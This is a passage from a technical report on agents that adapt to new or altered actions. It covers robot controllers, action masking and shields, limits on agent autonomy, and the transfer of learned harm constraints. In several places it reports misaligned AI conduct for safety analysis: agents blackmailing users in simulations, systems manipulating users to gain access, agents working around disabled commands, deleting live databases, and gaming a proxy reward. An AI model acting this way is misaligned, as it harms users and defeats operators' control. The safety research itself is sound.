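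The first row is called zero-shot, but the agent still adapts in context as it walks, even without practice. The network's internal activity was similar across four kinds of humanoid during the first second, but by the fifth second it had formed a separate cluster for each body.

#### Locked joints and missing legs

Liu and colleagues then damaged or altered real robots, always using the same network weights:

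- They locked one knee of a walking Go2, which left it with three usable legs. It tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking again after two or three seconds.
- They locked the wheels of a rolling robot. It changed to walking, and went back to rolling when they unlocked the wheels.
- They cut off a robot's lower legs, which removed four joints. At first it stepped on the spot. According to the paper's text, it took seven or eight seconds to discover that large swings of the thighs would move it forwards, though a caption says tens of seconds.
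- They made a robot dog stand on two legs with no ankle motors. It fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

Three-legged walking was outside the range of bodies used in training, so the first result is especially good evidence of adaptation. But these are single demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues do not say how often each one worked. In the last case, the robot had to fall before it could walk, which is a drawback of learning this way.

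The agent's history contains states and actions but no rewards. The agent can detect a locked wheel because commands to the wheel stop having their usual effect. It would not be able to detect a motor that overheats while still turning normally, unless the robot's sensors measured temperature.

LocoFormer can adapt to losing a joint more easily than to gaining one. It has one fixed list of outputs that covers the joints of most current robots, and each robot uses the outputs that apply to it. A joint outside that list would have no output, so the agent could not control it, whatever it had learnt from its history.

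### A shared space of movements

A human hand and a robot gripper can both move a cup to the right, although their controls have nothing in common. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions*, Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues (2026) tried to represent such movements in the same way for every body. Their training data contained 50,000 recordings each from human hands, a two-armed humanoid and a single robot arm.

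The training uses three networks. An inverse-dynamics network, like those described in earlier sections for learning action embeddings, takes the camera images from before and after a movement and outputs 64 numbers, called a latent action. A forward network predicts the second image from the first image and the latent action. A third network predicts the recorded hand movement from the latent action. Without this third network, the latent actions may encode the scene's appearance instead of the movement.

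Huang and colleagues tested whether bodies shared these latent actions by combining one from a recording of the robot with an image of a human hand. In the predicted video, the human hand moved right and up, as the robot's had. When they instead encoded each body's commands directly, the human hand barely moved.

#### Fitting a translator

The new robot had two arms with jointed hands, and its task was to pick up an object and put it back down using the right arm. Each command consisted of 25 numbers. Huang and colleagues trained a small two-layer network, the translator, to turn these commands into latent actions. They trained it on 7,265 simulated attempts by the new robot, including failures, and also made small adjustments to the shared networks. This is fine-tuning, so the result is not zero-shot.

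The translator lets the system predict the outcome of a command but cannot produce commands, so a separate policy, already trained on the new robot, generated 500 possible command sequences. The system predicted the outcome of each sequence, then executed the average of the three whose predicted images were closest to a target image from a demonstration.

| How the robot chose its movements | Success rate |
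|---|---|
| Predictions using shared latent actions | 22% |
| Predictions from a model trained only on the new robot | 18% |
| Average of all 500 proposals, with no predictions | 17% |
| Predictions using separate encodings for each earlier body | 15% |

The shared latent actions helped, but only by five percentage points over making no predictions. The last row suggests that experience with other bodies can be harmful if the network represents their actions separately. The model with separate actions also got worse as Huang and colleagues added training bodies, while the one with shared latent actions improved. All these prediction models used an image encoder already trained on video, so the encoder does not explain the difference between them.

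In *Continuous-Action World Models*, Li and Liu (2026) build a similar shared space from recorded movements instead of images and use one decoder for all robots.

### Reusing knowledge of the task

ReMAP, the system in *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, carries over even less knowledge of how to move. It uses a simplified agent, essentially a moving mass with no legs, to learn what a task requires. The tasks are to reach a position or keep to a speed, either forwards or backwards. One network infers the current task from the last 48 steps, and another turns that task into commands such as "move forwards at 2 metres per second".

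These two networks then stay fixed and give the same kinds of command to four simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Each body has its own low-level controller, trained by reinforcement learning to follow such commands. This training took about 300 rounds for the cheetah and the ant, and about 3,000 for the hopper and the walker, which fall over more easily. Another small network learns during deployment how long each body should follow one command before it gets the next.

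On the half-cheetah, ReMAP's average squared error in reaching positions was 2.16, compared with about 20 for the two best alternatives, which learnt the task and the movements together. All three had almost the same error in keeping to a speed. ReMAP used about 38 million steps of experience for the four bodies, while MELTS, one of the alternatives, used 160 million.

This saves a lot of work for someone with many robots and a few tasks. But each new body needs its own trained controller before it can do anything, so ReMAP does not solve the problem of unfamiliar joints. It also requires goals that make sense for every body, so the paper excludes, for example, tasks that depend on a particular kind of hand.

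### What the new body has to supply

The table compares the main experiments by how much data they needed from a body not seen in training. Only the first two results are zero-shot.

| Work | Training bodies | New body | Result | Data from the new body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohlinger and Peters | 49 robots and their variants | Robot dog with a spine joint | Walked very well; no success rate | Description only |
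| *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* | 817 generated robots | Real Go2 and H1 | Both walked, the H1 less well; no success rate | Description only |
| Liu and colleagues | About 100,000 generated robots | Ten existing robots | 0.96 of a possible 1, then 0.98 | Its own movements, then five seconds of practice |
| Huang and colleagues | Human hands and two robots | Two arms with jointed hands | 22% success | 7,265 attempts, plus a trained policy |
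| *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* | One simplified agent | Four simulated bodies | Low tracking error; no success rate | Training for a separate controller |

The results can't be ranked against each other, because picking up objects with a jointed hand is much harder than walking towards a goal. The first three rows all involve walking or rolling, and in each case the new joints were used for a familiar task. If engineers fitted a gripper to a robot dog, URMA could process the gripper's description and would send it commands, but its training never rewarded picking things up.

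## What safety a fixed action set provides

A robot dog without a gripper cannot pick up a knife. If engineers fitted a gripper, a dog trained only to walk still would not know how to pick one up. A designer who relies on facts like these to keep an agent safe is relying on four premises:

1. The surrounding system carries out only the commands on a list.
2. Someone has judged every command on the list and found it acceptable.
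3. Combinations of acceptable commands are also acceptable.
4. If someone connected a new command anyway, the agent could not use it well.

The first three premises concern the interface limit, and the last concerns the competence limit. Competence also matters for combinations of actions, since a harmful combination does no damage until an agent finds it. If the three interface premises hold, the agent is safe however capable it is, and its incompetence adds protection only if one of them fails.

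### Checking every action before it runs

The best support for the interface premises comes from provably safe reinforcement learning, where a program checks actions before the agent can take them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) defines the check as a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if the program has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers at least one further action that passes.

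In action masking, the agent can choose only from the actions that pass. The program sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the rest:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), with the sum over all actions b that pass.

Suppose a cart runs along a track that ends in a drop at position 6. At each step it can accelerate, coast or brake, which changes its speed by 1, 0 or −1, and it then moves forward by its new speed. At position 3 with a speed of 1, accelerating would take it to position 5 with a speed of 2. It would still be on the track, but even if it braked at the next step, it would move one more position and fall. Accelerating therefore fails the check, while coasting and braking pass. If the policy gives the three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the mask changes them to 0%, 60% and 40%.

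Krasowski and colleagues prove that an agent that starts in a state with a verified action can stay in safe states until the end of the episode. Each verified action leads only to states with another verified action, so the mask always leaves the agent at least one action. The proof makes no assumption about the policy, so it applies to agents of any skill, including one trained to drive off the edge.

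In one set of experiments on balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated drone, ordinary agents kept breaking the safety limits even after their learning had levelled off. Agents with a program checking their actions never broke the limits, whether the program masked unsafe actions or corrected them after the agent had chosen.

The proof needs a conformant model, meaning it covers everything the real system might do that affects safety. If the model does not allow for the cart's brakes wearing out and they do, the check will pass actions that send the cart over the edge. The sensors must also report the state within known error bounds. A designer who is unsure of the model can make the check stricter, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent under too strict a check may do only trivial things, such as keeping a car stopped at the side of the road.

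The proof does not depend on the action set staying fixed. For example, engineers might add a turbo command to the cart. If the check rejects every command it has no model for, the mask blocks the turbo command and the guarantee still holds, provided the turbo hardware does not change how the cart coasts and brakes. Once someone has modelled the command, the check can allow it wherever it is safe, and the guarantee holds however well or badly the agent uses it.

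Removing an action is the least disruptive change for a network with fixed outputs, but it can weaken a safety guarantee more than adding one does. Without its brake, the moving cart has no verified action, so its safety proof no longer holds.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to learn the model from recorded moves, instead of having an engineer supply it, and use it to build a shield, a program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. The guarantee then holds with a stated level of confidence instead of with certainty. But a new command has no recorded moves until someone has tried it, so a learnt shield has the same shortage of data as a learnt embedding.

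### Harmless commands that add up

Masking can deal with harmful combinations of commands because its check looks ahead, whereas people who review a list of commands may well consider them one at a time. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) points out that two capabilities can jointly produce a third that neither gives alone. For example, an agent can leak private files if it can both read them and send messages, but not if it can do only one of these.

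Looking ahead becomes harder once the designer tolerates some risk, as most must. If every action has an independent 0.1% risk of disaster, the risk over a thousand actions is 63%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that an older kind of shield, which blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor, does not guarantee any limit on the total risk.

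They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with at least one safe policy. Suppose a robot is equally likely to end up in either of two rooms. Each room has a harmless door and a door that leads to certain disaster, and the designer accepts a total risk of 50%. A robot that would take the bad door in only one room stays within the limit, but a robot that would take it in both does not. The shield's decision can depend only on the room the robot has entered, not on what the robot would have done in the other. If the shield permits the bad door in both rooms, the second robot exceeds the limit. If it blocks the bad door in either room, it interferes with a robot that would take the bad door only in that room and was therefore within the limit.

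Heck and colleagues' own shields take the agent's history into account. Some guarantee that the limit is met and block far fewer actions than a zero-risk shield would, but building them can require a large record of past actions.

Even an imperfect shield can reduce safety violations. In a grid world from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent could slip into lava, and the designers set the tolerated risk at 1% or 0.1%. Shielded agents broke the safety rule only a few times during training, while an unshielded agent learnt to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout.

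### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

All these shields need a model of the environment, and no one has a complete one for an agent that works on the open internet. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes a rule that doesn't need a model. Regulators would limit how many actions an agent can take in a row before a person has to step in.

The proposal depends on a fixed action set. Osogami argues that the state of the open world is hard to define or observe, whereas the action space is "well-defined at development". Developers can therefore leave out commands that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Long sequences of harmless-looking actions can still be dangerous. Under the simplest version of the rule, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. Developers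 would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit on consecutive actions and the evidence for it.

Existing rules often treat the amount of training computation as a sign of danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami objects that agents increasingly gain abilities from computation they do while running. Agents that adapt in context do this, and a limit on action sequences would still apply to them.

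Adding a command undermines the evidence, though. An agent with ten commands has 100,000 possible sequences of five actions. With an eleventh command, it has 161,051, and none of the 61,051 new sequences has a safety record. Applied strictly, the rule would require a much shorter limit until someone had tested the enlarged set.

A fixed action set is also hard to check for safety when its actions are defined broadly. Osogami's examples of elementary actions include writing a document and using an external tool. A tool that runs any code the agent writes counts as one action, but judging whether it is safe means judging every program the agent might write. Osogami accepts that an agent is not ready for deployment if its actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe.

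Limits on the number of actions are hard to apply to robots because robots act so quickly. LocoFormer, the walking controller that adapts to damage, takes about 50 actions a second and needed two or three seconds to recover from a locked knee. A limit of 100 actions between human interventions might have stopped it from adapting, but someone would have had to intervene every two seconds. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects on the world. This would exclude a language model's internal reasoning, but all of a robot's actions would still count.

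### Why AlphaGo does not threaten its opponents

A rival view is that an agent's restraint comes from what it models and was trained for, and has little to do with its action set. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, could in principle arrange its stones to spell out a threat, which might frighten its opponent into resigning. It never does this, and neither more computing power nor a larger board would make it start. It learnt from records of human games, from playing against itself, or both, depending on the version, and its model of the game covers positions and moves but not the opponent's fears.

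The example shows a weakness in the premise that someone has judged every command, because even a few commands can have a great many effects. Placing a stone is about as harmless as a command can be, yet a series of stones could carry a message that no reviewer had in mind.

AlphaGo is less convincing as evidence that agents in general will restrain themselves. If it had trained against realistic simulations of people who gave up when threatened, it would probably have learnt to threaten them. Language models have already learnt a great deal about people from text. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites simulations in which misaligned agents blackmailed their users. The agents didn't need an unusual command to do this, because an ordinary message can contain a threat.

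In-context adaptation could weaken AlphaGo's kind of restraint even without such training. Suppose a Go program learnt from its history during deployment, and its human opponents tended to resign when it dragged out a lost game. The program might learn to drag games out without any concept of boredom. It would be much less likely to discover written threats, because it would first have to spell one by chance.

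Defenders of a fixed action set can reply that it limits what an agent can do, regardless of what the agent models. A program that can only place stones cannot make a bank transfer, however well it understands banks. This is an advantage because engineers can read a list of commands much more easily than they can find out what a neural network has learnt.

A fixed action set limits only what an agent's commands do directly. The agent's output can also affect what the people who read it do next. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends planning for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. An agent could get a new command this way without breaking through its interface.

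### What methods for unseen actions change

None of the methods in the earlier sections lets an agent execute a command that its environment does not support. This is true even of Hou and colleagues' byte-generating agent, which can propose almost anything.

A network with four outputs can send only four commands, even if the machine it controls would accept a hundred. An agent that composes its own commands may discover any command the machine accepts, including one that the engineers forgot to disable. Restricting the system to listed commands then depends entirely on the machine's own checks.

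All the methods weaken the competence limit, but at different speeds and under different conditions.

| Family | When the agent can use a new action | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by supplied features or recordings | At once | Accurate information about the action, and similar actions in training |
| Embeddings learnt from new trials, as in LAICA | After trials and further training | A training process that keeps running |
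| Recurrent agents, such as SymLA | After trials, with fixed weights | Effects or rewards it can observe, and controls like those in training |
| Transformers, such as Headless-AD | After trials, with fixed weights | A memory long enough to hold the results, and effects like those in training |
| Robot controllers, such as URMA and LocoFormer | At once from a description, or after seconds of movement | A familiar task, such as walking |

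Methods that supply the agent with features of new actions weaken the limit imposed by a fixed action set fastest, because the agent may use a dangerous tool competently on its first attempt. They also leave people the most control, because people can withhold the information about a tool, whereas agents that learn by trial don't need that information once the command is connected.

Some methods also make combinations easier to find. AGILE takes the other tools into account when it scores each one, so it is more likely to find a harmful combination if that combination earns reward, though it cannot make new combinations possible.

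Losing the competence limit can raise the risk of serious harm even if the interface is as reliable as before. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone connects a dangerous command by mistake, and a 5% chance that the agent would then do serious harm with it. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a new method raises the agent's chance of doing harm to 50%, the overall risk rises to 0.5%.

Greater competence can also reduce risk, because agents can do harm through ignorance. If the button that used to raise a shield now fires a gun, a network with fixed outputs will fire whenever it would have raised the shield. An agent that can learn what the button does may stop if it has a reason to avoid firing, but if it learns by trial, it may have to fire at least once to find out.

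### Systems that would adapt

So far in this report, "agent" has meant any program that chooses actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The difference between a policy that keeps pressing the wrong button and one that adjusts is central to this definition.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. Choosing right gets it the cheese with a probability of

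0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left with a probability of 0.30. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, the two probabilities would trade places. A mouse that learnt about the change and started choosing left would count as an agent.

A thermostat would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known of the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent.

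Under the same definition, the training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy alone generally does not, because its weights are frozen. The Breakout network with swapped commands is an example of such a frozen policy.

An in-context learner such as Headless-AD also has frozen weights, but it changes its choices when the effects of its actions change. It is an agent in the spirit of the definition, at least for the kinds of change it can learn about.

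Whether Headless-AD's policy changed depends on whether "policy" means the fixed function π_θ(a | o, C), which turns observations and histories into actions, or the way the system currently responds to what it observes. Kenton and colleagues' account of repeated trials supports the second reading. They let the mouse adjust its decision rule using earlier episodes, then ask what rule it would settle on if the ice were different in all of them. Headless-AD would pass this test with its memory intact, but fail if a program erased the memory after every episode.

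Jain and colleagues' zero-shot policy is an intermediate case. It changes its choices only when it receives a new embedding for a tool. The definition requires that the system can learn of the change, so the policy's classification depends on whether the person or program that updates the embeddings counts as part of the system.

Kenton and colleagues test whether a system is directing its behaviour at an outcome by checking whether it adapts. By that test, most of the direction in ordinary reinforcement learning comes from the training process, which people can stop before deployment. An in-context learner still has some of that direction after deployment, which matters when someone tries to restrict what it can do. When researchers locked the wheels of a robot running LocoFormer, it started walking. The researchers wanted this adaptation, but an agent that can work around a locked wheel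 may also work around a command that its operators disabled on purpose, if another command has the same effect.

### The pressure to connect more commands

The interface limit lasts only as long as people keep it in place, and they have good reasons to relax it. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, AI systems that act for themselves will outcompete systems that only give advice. If human approval takes half the time of every decision, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double the speed of the process. The owner therefore gains more from removing the approval step as the AI improves.

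Retraining used to discourage engineers from adding new commands because it was expensive. It also gave them an occasion to test the agent again before releasing it. Both safeguards are lost when an agent can use a new tool immediately, without retraining.

The number of commands available to language-model agents can grow quickly once connecting them is easy. Stein collected 177,436 public tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Over that period, the share of use that went to tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65%. Stein estimated use from downloads, so some of these tools may rarely run. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove much of the increase, and these are the hardest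 to judge in advance.

The tools are often worth the effort right away. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark of computer tasks, adding tools made most models more accurate and reduced the number of steps they needed.

AI systems are also taking over some toolmaking. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of new tool servers (the programs that offer tools to agents) in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. As AI systems make more tools for one another, the list of commands may grow faster than people can assess the new entries.

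Accidents, however, give companies a reason to withhold commands with irreversible effects. Stein mentions agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also lists regulation, fear of rare disasters, and worry about many systems failing together as possible constraints, but predicts that the pressure to let AI systems act will remain.

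Governance rules can make each new command harder to add. The framework in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) calls for stricter controls on systems with more capabilities and lighter ones on low-risk systems, so developers would have a reason to leave out commands of little use. Osogami's proposal would deliberately slow the growth of autonomy by requiring developers to gather evidence before each extension. Action masking also adds work, because the program has to check every available action at each step and someone has to model each new one.

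Regulators could also watch the tools themselves. Stein tracked tools for financial transactions as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Public listings can give early notice. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own.

These safeguards probably work best on obviously dangerous commands, such as transferring money. They are weaker against commands that look harmless individually but can do harm in combination. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools. Adding another tool creates 20 more pairs, but whoever connects it may check only the tool itself.

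## Whether learned restraints carry over to new actions

A kitchen robot that has learned to keep its knife away from people may or may not do the same with a new blade. Experiments on unseen actions have mostly measured whether an agent can use the new actions well. Knowledge about harm could carry over in the same way as skill, but skill can also carry over without that knowledge.

### A separate signal for harm

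Researchers often train agents to limit harm in a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a budget to the ordinary tuple:

(S, A, T, R, γ, c, δ)

The cost c(s, a) measures the harm that action a does in state s. The cost budget δ caps the harm that may build up over an episode. Leaving out the discount factor, the agent's aim is to

maximise E[ r₁ + r₂ + … ], subject to E[ c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ δ.

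A designer could instead subtract harm from the reward, but would then have to decide how much reward to subtract per unit of harm. With a harm budget, training can find this amount, λ, automatically. It maximises the reward minus λ times the harm, raising λ while the agent is over budget and lowering it while the agent is under.

The budget limits only the average harm per episode. With a budget of 1, an agent that does no harm in nine episodes and 10 units of harm in the tenth is within its limit. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) aimed for a stricter rule, under which the agent must meet the constraint with probability one. Their method adds the remaining budget to the state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out.

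Krasowski and colleagues classify constrained training as a soft constraint. The agent can still take any action and may do harm while it learns. It usually ends up safer, but without a formal guarantee. Action masking gives a guarantee but needs a model of the system.

### A cost model that has seen no harm

The earlier example of tools with two features, reach and force, shows how an agent can break its budget with a new tool. Suppose the reward now equals the tool's reach and the cost equals its force. The training tools (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) give rewards of 1, 2 and 3, all at zero cost. The agent fits one linear model to the rewards and another to the costs. With a little weight decay, both weights in the cost model are 0, so it predicts zero cost for every tool, including a new one with enough force to exceed the budget.

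The agent then chooses between two new tools with a budget of 1.

| Tool | Predicted reward | True reward | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 5) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The agent picks (4, 5), earns the expected reward of 4, and does five times the permitted harm. Because its reward estimates are right, a test that measured only reward would not detect the harm. Such a test would have revealed the mistake in the original example, where the agent misjudged the reward.

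Correcting the cost model after training might not be enough if the agent scores tools by reward minus λ times cost. Every training episode had a cost of 0, which is under the budget, so λ would have fallen to 0. The agent would then ignore even an accurate cost prediction of 5.

### When a cost estimate carries over

A single forceful tool in training could correct the cost model. If training had included the tool (1, 1), with a cost of 1, the only linear model that fits all four tools would give reach a weight of 0 and force a weight of 1. It would predict a cost of 5 for (4, 5), and an agent that kept to its budget would choose (2.5, 0). The estimate carries over because the features include the property that causes the harm, that property varied in training, and its relation to cost is the same for the new tool. However, producing the training example requires causing or simulating some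 harm.

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) fitted a linear safety model to logs of arbitrary actions, then added a layer that corrects the agent's action before it runs. In their simulated tasks, the agent never broke a constraint, even while learning. Such a model can assess new combinations of familiar controls, but if a control was never moved in the logs, they contain no information about its effects.

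Costs are easier to reuse if they depend on where an action leads and not on which command the agent gave. Write M(s, a, s′) for how often the agent can expect to visit state s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. If c(s′) is the cost of being in s′, the expected future cost is

Q_c(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) c(s′), with the sum over all states s′.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) separates movement from cost so that an agent can adapt quickly to new cost functions. When an agent gains a new action instead, the old costs still apply, but the successor representation has no entry for that action. An agent that could predict where the new action leads could reuse what it knows about harmful places.

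#### One robot's cost function in another robot

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, came closest to testing whether learned restraints carry over to new actions. They trained a cost function on a simple simulated robot, Point, and used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot with different controls. During Point's training, an evaluator (here a script with access to the true costs) labelled stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe, and the cost function, a neural network, was trained on these labels to classify each moment. For the transfer, the network received only information about the task, such as the distance to obstacles, and nothing about the robot's own body.

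The table compares Doggo agents trained with the true costs and with Point's cost function. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Task | Measure | True costs | Point's cost function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Return | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle | Share of steps that broke the limit | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal | Return | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal | Cost, with a budget of 40 | 40.9 | 37.3 |

The second robot was about as safe with the borrowed cost function, though it received somewhat less reward. So a learned judgement about harm can still apply after a complete change of controls if it concerns the surroundings. But the policy did not carry over. Doggo's agent learnt to act from scratch, with the cost function correcting its behaviour throughout, whereas an agent that uses a new tool zero-shot gets no such training. A cost function that ignores the robot's body also cannot detect harm that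 depends on the body, such as a kick.

To save the evaluator's time, Chirra and colleagues asked for scores only on stretches of behaviour that contained enough unfamiliar states. They also tried counting unfamiliar pairs of states and actions, but this hurt performance. Because their rule counted only states, the evaluator might not be asked about a new tool that did harm in familiar surroundings.

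### Harm during trials

An agent that learns by trial has to find out about some costs by incurring them. Suppose a machine has 20 unknown controls, of which one is useful and two are harmful. The agent tries them in random order until it finds the useful one. Each harmful control is equally likely to come before or after the useful one, so the expected number of harmful trials is 2 × ½ = 1. With h harmful controls and u useful ones, it is

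h / (u + 1).

The 17 remaining controls waste time but do not affect this number.

The agent meets a limit of one harmful trial per deployment on average, but it avoids harm in only a third of deployments. It tries one harmful control in another third and both in the rest. Remembering the first accident helps it avoid the second only if the two controls have something in common that the agent can recognise. Headless-AD gives its actions new random vectors in each deployment, so it would have to start again every time, and a thousand deployments would lead to about a thousand harmful trials.

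A description can prevent most harmful trials. Suppose warning labels mark 90% of harmful controls, and the agent tries marked controls last. The expected number of harmful trials falls to 2 × 0.1 × ½ = 0.1. If the labels also wrongly mark the useful control 5% of the time, the number rises to 0.15, because in those cases the agent tries all the unmarked controls and some of the marked ones before finding it.

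### A budget for agents that adapt in context

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that first appeared in September 2025, tried to limit harm during this kind of learning. They knew of no earlier study of safety in in-context reinforcement learning. Their method, SCARED (safe contextual adaptive reinforcement via exact-penalty dual), trains a transformer on many tasks with both rewards and costs. The policy is

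π(a | s, H, B),

where H is the history, including past costs, and B is the budget left in the current episode. B starts at δ, and the program subtracts each cost as it occurs.

The agent plays K episodes of each task and should keep the expected cost of every episode within the budget. One way to train it would be to give each episode its own λ, but this fixes the number of episodes in advance and can make training unstable. SCARED uses a single λ and penalises only overspending. If episode k has an expected return of Gₖ and an expected cost of Cₖ, the policy maximises

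Σ Gₖ − λ Σ max(Cₖ − δ, 0),

and the program then updates λ from the worst episode:

λ ← max(λ + η · maxₖ(Cₖ − δ), 0).

Suppose each episode has a budget of 3, and three episodes use 6, 4 and 2. The first two exceed the budget by 3 and 1, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 2. The third episode's unused budget does not reduce this penalty. After the three episodes, λ rises by 3η.

Moeini and colleagues proved, under some assumptions, that if these updates converge, the result is the best policy that stays within the budget. They did not prove that the updates will converge.

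#### New maps and new speeds

The main test, SafeDarkRoom, adds hidden obstacles (25 in one setting) to Dark Room, the grid with a hidden goal that Laskin and colleagues used. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and each step onto an obstacle gives a penalty of 1. Goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre, where the agent starts, in training and mostly near the edges in the test. A continuous version used simulated Point and Car robots. In a third environment, a simulated half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant" were given target speeds held out from training.

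In all these environments, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as its history grew. It took more risks and earned higher returns when the budget was larger, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. A version of Algorithm Distillation trained on the histories of safe learners did fairly well in the grid, but with the ant its costs rose and its returns fell. Two methods that update their weights during the test did not learn to act safely.

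The actions and their effects stayed the same as in training, and the agent had to learn which places were dangerous or how fast it could go. In the grid, SCARED's network outputs a probability for each training action, so it would have no output for an added one. The agent also could not detect a hidden obstacle before hitting one. Moeini and colleagues note that the method needs a cost signal and does not remove the risk from unmodelled hazards.

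### Checking each action against the remaining budget

SCARED's policy receives the remaining budget as an input, but nothing stops it from choosing an action that is likely to exceed it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, added a check. Several networks, trained alongside the policy, each predict the future cost of an action from the state and the history. The shield takes the highest prediction, Q⁺(a), and calculates a margin:

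b(a) = B − Q⁺(a).

A negative margin means the action will probably exceed the budget. For a list of discrete actions, the shield multiplies each action's probability by exp(−max(−b(a), 0)) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the remaining budget is 2, and the policy gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Their predicted costs are 5, 2 and 1. Only the first action exceeds the budget, with a margin of −3, so the shield multiplies its probability by e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. After rescaling, the probabilities are 7%, 70% and 23%. Unlike action masking, this shield still occasionally allows the over-budget action. A stricter version that removes such actions gave similar results in most environments.

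The table shows how the shield changed SCARED's average results over a range of budgets.

| Task | What was new in the test | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | Places of goals and obstacles | +54% | −44% |
| Point robot | Places of goals and obstacles | +36% | −2% |
| Car robot | Places of goals and obstacles | +10% | −1% |
| Ant | Target speed | +31% | −74% |
| Half-cheetah | Target speed | −39% | −81% |

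These are good results, but again the agent had the same actions in training and testing. Two details are worrying for new actions. With the Point and Car robots, the shielded agent did more harm than SCARED in the first episode or two, when it had learned least about its task. The shielded agent also sometimes exceeded budgets close to zero, which a designer would choose for serious harm.

#### What the shield would make of an unseen tool

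Kwon and colleagues proved a bound on how far the margin can fall in one step:

next margin ≥ b(a) − Δ − Lε.

Δ is how much too low the cost prediction for this step was, given the cost that followed and the predictions for the next state. The other term covers errors in predicting the next state, where ε is the size of the error and L is how quickly the cost predictions change between states. Kwon and colleagues say the bound does not certify that the whole system is safe.

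With the tool (4, 5), the shield would calculate a margin of 1 − 0 = 1 and let the agent use it. The tool then costs 5, so Δ is 5, and the bound correctly allows the margin to fall to −4. But nobody can know Δ for an unseen tool until the agent has used it.

Taking the highest of several networks' predictions might help, though partly by luck. Without weight decay, each network's weight for force would keep its random starting value. If three networks had weights of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, they would predict costs of −1.5, 0.5 and 2. The highest exceeds the budget of 1, so the shield would make the agent less likely to use the tool. With weight decay, all three would predict about 0.

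A more cautious system could tighten its limits whenever something changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated car merging onto a motorway. In its simplest form, the method divides the remaining safety budget by the number of steps left, so a budget of 10 over 50 steps allows 0.2 per step. It lowers that limit if it predicts greater danger or conditions seem likely to change faster than the agent can adapt. The agent broke safety rules less often than agents with fixed limits or none. The changes involved traffic, other drivers and sensor noise, but a designer could presumably lower the limit when a new command arrives too.

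### Finer actions and flawed rewards

A cost function, like a reward, can also leave out some kinds of harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied agents trained on a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designer wants. In one task, the designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Small networks learnt to let cars merge smoothly from a slip road onto a motorway. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the passengers in those cars stuck.

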